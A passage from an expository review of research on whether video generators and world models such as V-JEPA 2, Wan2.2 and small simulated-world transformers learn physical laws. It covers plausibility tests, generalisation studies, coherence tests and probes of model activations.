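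A more recent system, from *PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), did better by keeping a written record of the important events so far. For each short window, a language model used this record to describe what should be visible, and the system measured how well the actual frames matched the description. It chose correctly in 67.2% of pairs, still far below people. Yoo and colleagues also found that seven of the 506 pairs contained two identical videos, so any system could only guess on those.

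### Comparing how well a generator denoises two clips

A diffusion generator has no predictor to compare with the next frames, but researchers can measure how well it denoises a given clip. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, added the same noise ε to a possible and an impossible clip and had the generator estimate it. Their score for a clip x is

loss(x) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₖ, k)‖²

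where xₖ is the clip mixed with noise at level k and ε̂ is the generator's estimate. They averaged over ten noise levels. Training minimises this same kind of error, so a lower loss roughly means that the generator gives the clip a higher probability. The error rate is the share of pairs in which the possible clip has an equal or higher loss.

Yuan and colleagues rendered 12 kinds of scene with violations such as a ball that teleports or a shadow without an object. Of the 12 generators they tested, Hunyuan T2V had the lowest average error, 43.6%, and AnimateDiff the highest, 60.8%. Guessing would give 50%. The averages hide large differences between scenes:

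| Scene | Hunyuan T2V | Wan2.1-14B | CogVideoX-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging pendulum | 21.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| Shadow seen from a moving camera | 38.3% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Cube hitting a pile of spheres | 50.0% | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| Cloth waving in wind | 77.1% | 34.3% | 81.4% |
| Flowing river | 68.0% | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| Average of all 12 scenes | 43.6% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

A generator that knew nothing about cloth should get about half of the pairs wrong, so an error rate near 80% means that something systematically lowers the loss of the impossible clips. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible events are visually simpler. In one of their cloth violations, part of the cloth suddenly freezes, and still cloth is easier to denoise than fluttering cloth. The same bias could also improve a generator's score when the violation adds clutter or jitter. These clips lack the crossed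 design of IntPhys, in which each ending appears in both a possible and an impossible clip, so differences in visual simplicity don't cancel out.

On IntPhys clips, Hunyuan's error fell to 30.5%, which is the study's best evidence that a generator distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. The other eight generators that Yuan and colleagues tested on these clips had errors between 43.6% and 51.1%. Wan2.1-14B, which had tied for second place on the researchers' own clips, came second to last, and AnimateDiff rose from last to third. The rankings differ too much between the two sets of clips to be measuring one general ability.

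*PhiZero* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison on real clips played forwards and backwards. Both versions contain the same frames, so they match closely without the need for a simulator. But reversed motion often obeys the laws of physics, as with a swinging pendulum, so this tests whether a model recognises the usual direction of events more than whether it recognises impossible ones.

### Speed and direction inside V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE

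A surprise score doesn't show which quantities a model computes. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for these quantities in V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2. They trained linear probes at every layer on rendered videos of a single ball with known motion. The probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, the accuracy of probes trained to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95%. Their accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

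A physics engine stores an object's velocity once and uses it for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues tested whether the networks do the same by comparing the parts of the activations that encode direction with those that separate possible from impossible clips. The two were nearly independent, with an average angle of 69° between them (90° would mean no overlap). The researchers conclude that the networks don't reuse shared quantities as an engine would.

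That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an engine that used direction to predict a ball's path could store the mismatch between prediction and observation separately from the direction, and a probe for impossible events would find only the mismatch. Many IntPhys violations, such as a cube turning into a cone, also don't involve direction. Repeating the comparison with only continuity violations would be a fairer test.

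An intervention showed that representing direction and detecting impossible events depend on shared processing. Joseph and colleagues suppressed the connections between nearby patches of video in the layers where direction first becomes readable. The accuracy of the direction probe (R²) fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%.

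They could also change the direction that probes read out, but only by adjusting dozens of activation dimensions together. A matching change in V-JEPA 2's predictions of later frames would have been stronger evidence. The study supports claim (a), a readable state, much better than claim (b), a state that the model uses. It also covers only encoders, whereas *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trains similar probes on video generators.

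### Surprise for the wrong reason

A model can pass a violation-of-expectation test by responding to something that merely accompanies the violation. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a clear case in V-JEPA 2. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height, which is impossible over the opening, or kept falling, which is impossible through the platform.

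V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, both over openings and on platforms. The results for openings alone would have suggested that the model had learned a rule about support, but the results for platforms showed the reverse. The error followed the ball's motion regardless of what was underneath it. Hristov and colleagues also found that changing the colours throughout a clip could lower a smaller V-JEPA 2 model's error, even though the physics stayed the same.

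This cue can't explain the 98% on IntPhys, because a model that found one ending harder to predict in every setting would get only half of the crossed pairs right. But a simpler rule than physics might be enough for that score. A model that expects whatever stood behind the screen to look the same when the screen drops will catch objects that vanish or change shape. One could reasonably call this a basic form of object permanence. The rule would not help with solidity or collisions, where the model has to work out a new outcome, and V-JEPA did poorly on both.

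*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) tests whether a model's surprise occurs where the violation does, by measuring surprise only in the part of each clip where the possible and impossible versions visibly differ. For a small V-JEPA partway through training on video from cameras worn by infants, the whole-clip and local scores gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. A similar model trained on other infant footage fell from about 80% to 54% on continuity under the local score, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. The much larger V-JEPA trained on ordinary web video rose from about 68% to 73%, which makes its result more credible.

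### Recognising an impossible event and avoiding one

Even a generator that recognised every violation could produce mostly impossible videos. Suppose it gives the one possible continuation of a scene a probability of 2% and each of 98 impossible ones 1%. The possible clip would get the higher probability in every paired comparison, but 98% of the generated videos would be impossible. The denoising test is also easier than generation because the generator receives the outcome, partly hidden by noise, and only has to remove the noise.

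The two abilities seem to be related. Yuan and colleagues had people rate the physics of videos from the generators they had tested. The ranking by these ratings agreed moderately with the ranking by denoising error, with a Kendall's tau of 0.44. Without ties, that would mean about 72% of generator pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

*Proprio* (2026) compared recognition and production in one generator, a fast version of Wan2.2. Its developers collected 45 of the generator's videos with clear physical errors, some deliberately prompted, and matched each with a real Physics-IQ clip. The real clip scored better in 37 of the 45 pairs on a measure based on the generator's denoising error. So the generator could produce events that scored worse than real ones on its own measure. However, real and generated clips also differ in other ways, and the pairs were selected by hand.

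Yoo and colleagues tested whether video generators tend to produce possible outcomes over impossible ones. They averaged the latents of a possible and an impossible IntPhys 2 clip over the interval of the violation, added noise, and had Wan2.1 and Cosmos-Predict2 denoise the result, with the two original clips as a guide. Human judges found fewer impossible outcomes when the starting noise was stronger. Stronger noise hides more of the mixture, so the generator has to supply more of the event itself, which suggests some preference for the possible version. But averaging two clips can produce a half-transparent ball, which may remain in the output when the noise is weak.

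A separate model can also recognise impossible events, as when developers use V-JEPA 2 to guide a generator on Physics-IQ. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports two limits of this approach. The generator must already be able to produce better videos, and V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent.

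## Models trained on worlds whose laws are known

Physics tests of Veo or Sora are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know exactly which footage the models were trained on. Some researchers avoid this problem by training their own models on data they generate from a chosen physical law. They can then leave a range of speeds out of the training data, for example, and check whether the model's output still follows the law at those speeds.

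### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on three kinds of simulated clip: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball flying sideways as it falls. The simulated world is 10 units wide, and each clip has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. In the training clips, the balls moved at 1 to 4 units per second and had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units. The out-of-range tests used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6 units per second, radii outside the training range, or both.

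The generators were latent diffusion transformers that received the first three frames of each clip, which are enough to determine the rest, and no text prompt. To check the autoencoder, Kang and colleagues passed simulated clips through it. For constant motion, this raised the average error in measured speed only from 0.0099 to 0.0105 units per second. So neither ambiguous input nor the autoencoder can explain a large error in this study.

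Inside the training range, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million clips of constant motion had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the measurement error. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A model with 90 million parameters had out-of-range errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips. Increasing the model's size to 456 million parameters didn't reduce the out-of-range error either. For collisions, Kang and colleagues also gave the model the balls' initial states as numbers or as text. The out-of-range error got slightly worse with numbers and much worse with text.

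In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on balls moving to the right at 2.5 to 4 units per second, then tested it on slower ones. In the generated videos, the slow balls sped up towards the training range, although no force acted on them. For example, a ball that moves at 1.5 units per second in the three given frames should travel 1.5 × 2.9 = 4.35 units in the remaining 29 frames, or 2.9 seconds. If the model instead moves it at 2.5 units per second, the slowest speed in the training data, the ball travels 2.5 × 2.9 = 7.25 units and ends up 2.9 units too far to the right, more than a quarter of the width of the picture.

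The models made such errors on only some of the missing speeds. When the training data contained only very slow balls (1 to 1.25) and very fast ones (3.75 to 4), the models shifted medium speeds towards one group or the other. With a narrower gap, they mostly got the missing speeds right. In the collision clips, the models also did well on missing pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples, though they could not extrapolate beyond the examples they had seen.

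A model that had settled on the simplest law for the training clips, that a ball keeps its speed, would have passed the test. One could still object that the test is unfair, because every clip also fit a rule that no ball moves faster than 4 units per second, and the data didn't show which of the two holds beyond the clips. That ambiguity may explain why the models failed, since they had no experience of other moving things to draw on, as people do.

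### What the models copy

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. When they added mirrored clips to the training data, so that balls moved both left and right, some slow balls suddenly turned around after the given frames. They suggest that the model had matched the slow ball to a reversed clip. But the reversed clip was not the closest match in velocity, since a ball moving right at 1.5 differs by 1 from a training ball moving right at 2.5 and by 4 from one moving left at 2.5. So the models reproduced familiar motion, but not always from the closest training example.

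The researchers then tested which features determine the match. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares and tested it on blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the colour and changed the shape right after the given frames, so blue balls became blue squares and red squares became red balls. Similar comparisons showed that the models were most likely to keep colour, followed by size, speed and then shape. The order was the same with an autoencoder from CogVideo, another generator.

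The models probably preserved colour over shape because training compares pictures numerically. Changing an object's colour alters every pixel of it, whereas turning a ball into a square alters only the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this idea with blue balls and red rings, because turning a ring into a ball means filling in its middle, which changes many more pixels. The models no longer consistently preserved colour, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring.

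After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, a video model was given frames of slow blue balls and generated frames in which they moved much faster. Colour has no effect on how a ball moves, so the model had learned a pattern in its training set that isn't a law of motion.

However, copying whole clips doesn't explain everything the models did. A model trained on some combinations of size and speed preserved most new combinations, with errors mainly at the extremes. Another was trained on clips of a moving square next to a resting ball, and of a ball bouncing off a wall next to a resting square. It correctly generated both objects moving at once.

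Kang and colleagues tested such recombination on a larger scale with PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars and jars fall and hit each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations. They reserved ten combinations for testing and had ten people judge whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training clips | Judged wrong, familiar combinations | Judged wrong, new combinations |
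|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Both model size and training data made a clear difference here, unlike in the speed tests. Kang and colleagues plausibly credit the variety of combinations more than the number of clips, but the two rose together. Training on 6 million clips of only six combinations would separate their effects. The judges also went by first impressions, so they may have missed smaller errors in speed or timing.

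In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of success and failure in eight simulated robot scenes. Their models, also trained from scratch, predicted each video from its first frame and the robot's actions. The table shows the average squared error, in thousandths, on pixels where something moves.

| Scene | What changed in the test | Familiar range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
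| Pushing cubes | number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Pouring water | amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Stacking cubes | target position | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Two-link arm | region to reach | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pushing sand | more grains | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pushing a rope | length of the rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Moving a cloth | size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Seven-joint arm | larger workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 |

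Xue and colleagues attribute the pattern to task complexity, since simple geometric motion carried over best. Their ranking is based on absolute increases in error, but the rope had a larger relative increase than the cloth, with an error nearly five times as large as before. Pixel error also can't distinguish wrong motion from wrong appearance. In some videos outside the familiar range, cubes abruptly vanished or part of the water disappeared, though the overall scores for those scenes changed little.

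### Building motion into the model

The information needed for the speed tests is present in the given frames, and a differently designed model can use it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, built five tasks with Kang's simulator, adding a ball that bounces and one that grows or shrinks as it moves. Their model first reduces each frame to a set of coordinates s, which describe where features are in the picture and how far they extend. From three frames it computes a velocity v and an acceleration a by subtraction. It then repeats three steps for each new frame:

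a → a + correction

v → v + a

s → s + v

The additions are fixed, and the network learns only the correction. The model draws the new frame by shifting and stretching the last given frame to fit the new coordinates. The table compares the model's average position errors with those of a standard diffusion transformer.

| Task | Standard, familiar range | Standard, outside it | Built-in motion, familiar range | Built-in motion, outside it |
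|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.081 | 0.705 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Free flight | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Collision | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| Bouncing | 0.064 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.075 |
| Growing or shrinking | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.040 | 0.046 |

The two best-known laws in this table are almost entirely built into the model's design. If the correction is zero, the coordinates move with constant acceleration, which exactly describes a ball at constant speed or in free flight. Collisions and bounces are better evidence of learning, since the network has to supply the sudden change in velocity. In those cases, the model's error grew by about half or less outside the range, while the standard model's error more than tripled.

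Li, Liu and colleagues also trained the model only on red balls moving right and found that it correctly continued a blue square moving left. A standard generator can turn a square into a ball, but this model is less likely to because it redraws the given square in a new place. The researchers have tested the method only on simple simulated objects.

Developers can also supply the law during training, without changing the architecture. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) reports that a generator rewarded for constant acceleration did better than OpenSora, an open generator, after ordinary fine-tuning. The tests used higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than those in training. In both cases people supplied the law, so neither result shows that a generator learns it from footage alone.

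### The same state must allow the same future

Kang's slow blue ball is an example of incoherence because the model predicted different futures for a red ball and a blue ball in the same mechanical state, with the same position, size and velocity. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a formal test for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The models it tests work on sequences of symbols, not video.

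Call q(s) the state that a history s leads to. The test has two parts:

- if q(s₁) = q(s₂), the model must allow the same continuations after s₁ and s₂
- if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), the model must find the continuations that are possible after one history and impossible after the other

A model can score almost perfectly on a test of its next step without keeping track of the world it was trained on. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, columns are hardly ever full, so a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it stores nothing about the board.

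"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) trained transformers, in its main experiment, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan based on real taxi trips. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes.

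| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered shortest | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models had a readable state, claim (a), but none was fully coherent. A map reconstructed from the best model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. Correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

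The scores look worse than the models' practical performance, partly because the test is strict. In the same-state comparison, a pair of histories scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one history but not the other. "Allowed" means that each step has a probability above 1%, so probabilities of 1.1% and 0.9% for the same turn count as a disagreement. Vafa, Chen and colleagues checked other thresholds and rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversarial sequences to avoid the sensitive threshold. A model trained on shortest routes can also be expected to give legal but roundabout turns a low probability, which lowers the score in the last column even if the model's map is correct.

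The incoherence has practical consequences when the models have to handle detours. The researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The random-route model, which had learned from much more varied routes, still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced, even though it got half of its same-state pairs wrong.

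Researchers could apply the same-state test to video. One clip might show a thrown ball and another might show a ball that has bounced off a wall, with both balls passing the same point at the same velocity. A coherent generator should continue the two flights identically, apart from random variation.

### What force law did a model of planetary orbits learn?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated a world with continuous states, in which planets orbit suns under Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

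Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, but it took Newton's law to explain them and to extend the explanation to other problems. To find out which kind of knowledge the transformer had, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task. Their reasoning was that a model which represents masses, positions and velocities should quickly learn any simple function of them. They chose the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

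F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

For our own solar system, the researchers gave the model 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and in another it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Symbolic regression on the predictions of a comparison model that received the true state produced the correct law every time.

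The finding is that the predicted forces followed no common law. The transformer probably didn't apply these formulas, since a formula search will return something even for predictions that follow no simple rule, and the result can then change with the sample.

The force test may also have been harder than it looks. If the sun is much heavier than the planet, the planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does. The planet's mass could then affect the positions only through a slight wobble of the sun. For Jupiter, that wobble is about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, which is smaller than the steps of 0.014 times that distance to which the researchers had rounded all positions. The comparison model was given the masses directly, while the transformer could hardly infer them. This doesn't explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the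 transformer could have learned a separate strength for each planet from the forces it was given.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues offer another explanation for how a model can predict well despite representing the state poorly. They trained models on the board game Othello and then had them reproduce the board. Even when the reproduced board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one, so the models had kept enough of the state to predict legal next moves.

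### Training choices that change the result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the transformer was trained. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. In the published model, a linear probe recovered coordinates from their symbols with an R² of only about 0.86. A model that represents positions inaccurately can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

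Liu and colleagues gave their models continuous coordinates instead of bins. Small prediction errors then accumulated until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely corrected this, because the models learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. With suitable noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins.

A model that received 100 past positions did not learn Newton's approach. Linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. For a model that received just two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

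Two positions leave little alternative to computing a force. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something equivalent to the last term. With 100 positions it can fit the curve and continue it, and the longer history in fact gave more accurate long-range predictions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse. That matters for video generators, which typically work on many frames together.

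An ellipse is a useful representation of an orbit only if nothing besides the sun pulls on the planet. Liu and colleagues suspect that a force-based model would work better in new situations, but they did not test this. Their simulations contained one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on distance, not on unknown masses. They used linear probes and did not repeat the search for a force law or intervene on the activations. The study shows that the representation depends on training choices, but it doesn't overturn the original result on the original task.

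### A lamp in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models closer to current generators. They adapted six pretrained image-to-video generators to only one task, predicting how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They froze the original weights and trained small add-ons on 5,206 simulated clips. The training error was the usual denoising error, with no term for any physical law, although the simulator that made the clips followed physical law.

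The lamp and its rod form a rigid pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical, L its effective length, g gravity and u the sideways position of the ceiling, then, leaving out slight friction,

θ″ + (g/L)·sin θ = −(u″/L)·cos θ

where two dashes mark an acceleration. Each generator received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, and numbers for the ceiling's movement and the pendulum's length.

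Before the extra training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards the best model, Wan2.2, had an average sideways error of 18.7 millimetres on unseen cases, which is less than the width of one pixel. In another test, the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through 63 clips. Wan2.2 followed the change accurately in 60 clips, four other models did so in 53 to 63, and the weakest, SANA-Video 2.0, did so in 27.

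Most of the motion consists of small swings, so a small average error doesn't show which laws a model obeys. The researchers therefore tested three consequences of the equation separately. All six generators showed resonance, with the lamp swinging most when the ceiling shook at the lamp's natural frequency. Five kept the lamp on the arc that a rigid rod would allow.

The last consequence is the most demanding. For small angles, the pull back towards the middle grows in proportion to the angle. At larger angles it grows more slowly, and at 60° it is about 17% weaker than proportional growth would make it. Large swings therefore take longer:

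T ≈ T₀·(1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period of small swings and θ₀ is the largest angle in radians. At 60° the period is 7.1% longer than at 10°. For a pendulum one metre long that is about 0.14 seconds per swing.

The training clips contained little evidence that wider swings take longer. The effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement, and only 1% of the two-second stretches of training footage, roughly 300, included swings beyond 45°. Five of the six generators still reproduced the longer period when given two seconds of a correct swing. To check that they weren't just continuing the rhythm of those two seconds, Li, Wang and colleagues replaced that footage with an artificial swing whose period didn't depend on the angle, and most of the effect remained.

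The generators also did better outside the training range than they would have by copying training examples. The lamps in training had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios were tested on lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, and their periods always corresponded to lengths below the training range for the shorter lamp and above it for the longer one. Wan's median errors in length were at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. Its periods depended mostly on the length shown in the picture, not the length given as a number, even when that number was wrong.

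### The law, the state and the handover

When the researchers released the lamp from rest at 60° and gave the generators only one frame, HunyuanVideo left the lamp motionless in the air. When given two seconds of a true swing that ended in the same pose, the model made the lamp swing correctly. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish three abilities that can fail separately.

| Ability | Test | Result |
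|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law | Show two seconds of a true swing and let the lamp continue | Five of six reproduce the longer period |
| Inferring the state | Release the lamp from rest at 45° or 60° after a single frame | Only Wan reproduces the longer period, in three of four runs |
| Carrying the state forward | Replace the generator's own last two seconds with true footage | The later sideways error falls by 61% to 76% |

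A pendulum's future depends on its position and velocity. A single frame shows only the position, so the generator has to supply a velocity. No velocity would keep an unsupported lamp at 60°, so a frozen lamp can't be explained by the missing velocity alone. In the training clips, every lamp began at rest, close to vertical, and moved only when the ceiling did. A generator that copied this pattern would keep the lamp still at 60°. This could explain why a generator fails to infer the state, even if it follows the law once the lamp is moving.

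The handover matters because each generator makes a 12-second video in stretches of two seconds. To start each new stretch, it gets the last two seconds of its own output as frames and has to recover the motion from them. When the researchers froze those frames at the final pose, the errors grew about tenfold. Starting new stretches more often, by keeping fewer new frames from each one, made Wan's swings die down up to twice as fast. Computer simulations of physics have a similar weakness, since their friction can depend on the size of the time step.

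Collisions were harder for Wan, which Li, Wang and colleagues also trained on videos of a block that rocks during an earthquake and loses speed each time it strikes the floor. In the generated videos, the block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have. True clips still showed the full loss of speed after passing through the autoencoder, so the decoder wasn't responsible. An impact contributes little to the training error because it is over in an instant, whereas the law governing a swing applies in every frame.

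Li, Wang and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the network. By that standard, they have good evidence that the generators learned a rule that carries over to new lengths, earthquakes and objects, which is part of claim (c). They did not check whether the activations encode the angle or velocity, so the study doesn't show what the generators compute to produce the motion.

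### From small and adapted models to large generators

Kang's largest model has 456 million parameters, while the larger version of Wan2.2 has 27 billion. Kang's training clips showed a few coloured shapes, whereas commercial generators learn from footage of a very wide range of subjects. With such broad training data, many tests that would otherwise require extrapolation require only interpolation, which even Kang's models did well. A large generator might therefore handle almost every ordinary speed without having learned a general rule, and only tests under unusual conditions would reveal this. The speed tests do show that a model with the standard design and training objective won't necessarily learn a general rule, even from millions of clips that obey the law perfectly.

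A success is more informative than a failure in one respect, because it shows that the ordinary denoising error can be enough for a generator to learn a law. The forced-response study is a clear example. But none of its six generators could make a lamp swing before the extra training, so the study shows what they can learn from about 5,000 clean clips, not what a user would get from them with a text prompt.

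The studies also disagree about the value of pretraining. Kang and colleagues trained Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on internet video, on their clips of constant motion. It did worse than their 90-million-parameter model both inside the training range (0.051 compared with 0.014) and outside it (0.908 compared with 0.358). Li, Wang and colleagues found that pretraining helped outside the training range. Their two small networks, trained without a pretrained generator, fitted ordinary cases about twice as accurately as Wan and reproduced the longer period after two seconds of footage. But they couldn't keep a lamp's shape when it started at 45° or 60°, and they merged three lamps into one in the middle of the picture, where every training clip had shown a single lamp. All six pretrained generators kept the lamps separate.

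Several differences could explain this. Stable Video Diffusion is much older than Wan2.2, and plain coloured discs look less like internet video than rendered lamps do. Kang and colleagues also trained Stable Video Diffusion for 300,000 steps, which may have overwritten some of what it had learned. Li, Wang and colleagues left Wan2.2's original weights unchanged. Running Kang's speed test on Wan2.2 with frozen weights and small add-ons would show whether a current generator can continue a motion faster than any in its new training clips.

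## Physical quantities inside video generators

The lamp study did not show what the generators compute to produce the motion. Researchers can look for physical quantities in the activations, as Chen and colleagues did for depth in Stable Diffusion. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati and colleagues argue that video generators "know more than they show". They could tell possible events from impossible ones using the activations of three open generators, although generators like these often produce impossible events.

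### Running a generator backwards

A generator normally starts from noise, so it has no activations for a clip that already exists. Esmati and colleagues obtained them by running the denoising process in reverse. In the notation of the first section, z is the latent, k is the proportion of noise in it, c is the prompt or conditioning frame and v is the network's prediction. With a step size of Δ, the two directions are

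ordinary step: z → z − Δ·v(z, k, c)

reverse step: z → z + Δ·v(z, k, c)

The reverse run starts from the clean latent of the clip and ends in noise. Each step is approximate, because reversing it exactly would require the prediction for the noisier latent, which the step has not yet produced. Smaller steps reduce the error. When the researchers generated a video from the recovered noise, they got the original clip back with minor flaws.

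Esmati and colleagues applied this method to WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, using clips from IntPhys and InfLevel. At a noise level halfway to pure noise, they averaged the activations in each of the diffusion transformer's roughly 30 successive blocks over the whole clip. They then trained a linear probe on each block's averages to label single clips as possible or impossible. The probes for WAN-1.3B correctly labeled 81.27% of unseen clips on average, compared with 71.36% for the encoder V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. All three generators scored higher than all four encoders in the comparison. The same kind of probe performed at chance when trained on the latent.

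These percentages aren't comparable with V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys, which came from choosing between two matched clips without training on labelled examples. The generators' lead disappeared on IntPhys 2, where every model scored between about 55% and 68%.

The activations held more than a verdict on each clip. On Kang's simulated clips of balls in flight, linear probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly in all three generators. For the starting velocity, R² was 0.88 in WAN-1.3B and at least 0.99 in the other two. (An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

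Esmati and colleagues needed many small steps to get these results. With 20 reverse steps instead of 100, the accuracy of WAN's plausibility probes fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the recovered noise still reproduced the clip fairly well. Esmati's group concludes that the physical information depends on the exact path between noise and video. A simpler explanation is that large steps produce latents unlike any the network was trained on, which distorts its activations. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) instead added random noise to each clip's latent, as developers do in training, ran the network once, and could still read speed and direction very accurately. They used larger models and tested different quantities, but their results make it unlikely that physical information in general depends on the exact path.

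Ordinary noise hides a clip, but the reverse run uses the clip to compute noise from which it can be reproduced. Successful probes at high noise levels therefore don't show that a generator determines the physics early when it makes a new video.

### Which blocks matter

The plausibility probes worked best in the second half of the networks, for example at block 22 of 30 in WAN. To see which blocks affect the output, Esmati and colleagues generated videos from the noise recovered for 180 physically possible scenes, adding random noise to the activations of one block at a time. They then ran each new video backwards through the model and used the probes to measure how implausible it had become. In WAN, disturbing one of the first nine blocks increased implausibility the most, with a peak around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, while LTX was sensitive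 in both early and late blocks.

So disturbing the blocks that were easiest to read did not do the most damage. Huang and Chang found a similar mismatch in their small counting network. But noise in an early block passes through every later block, so it can do more damage even if that block has nothing to do with physics. The researchers also measured the damage only with their own probes, which may react to blurred or broken objects as well as to impossible events. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about where a generator uses physical information.

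### What the latent already contains

Esmati and colleagues infer from the chance result on the latent that the transformer itself constructs the physical signal. Ghorbani (2026) disputes this in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. A network computes its activations from the latent, the prompt and any added noise, so they can't contain information about the clip that is missing from both the latent and the prompt. The transformer can only make the information easier to read.

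The probe on the latent was poorly suited to finding it, because averaging over time removes most traces of an object that vanishes or appears. Suppose one number in the latent is 1 when a ball covers a certain spot and 0 when it doesn't. A ball that arrives and stays might give 0, 0, 1, 1, and a ball that flickers in and out might give 0, 1, 0, 1. Both sequences average 0.5, and the changes between frames add up to 1 in both if a disappearance counts as −1. If every change counts as positive, the total is 1 for the ball that stays and 3 for the ball that flickers.

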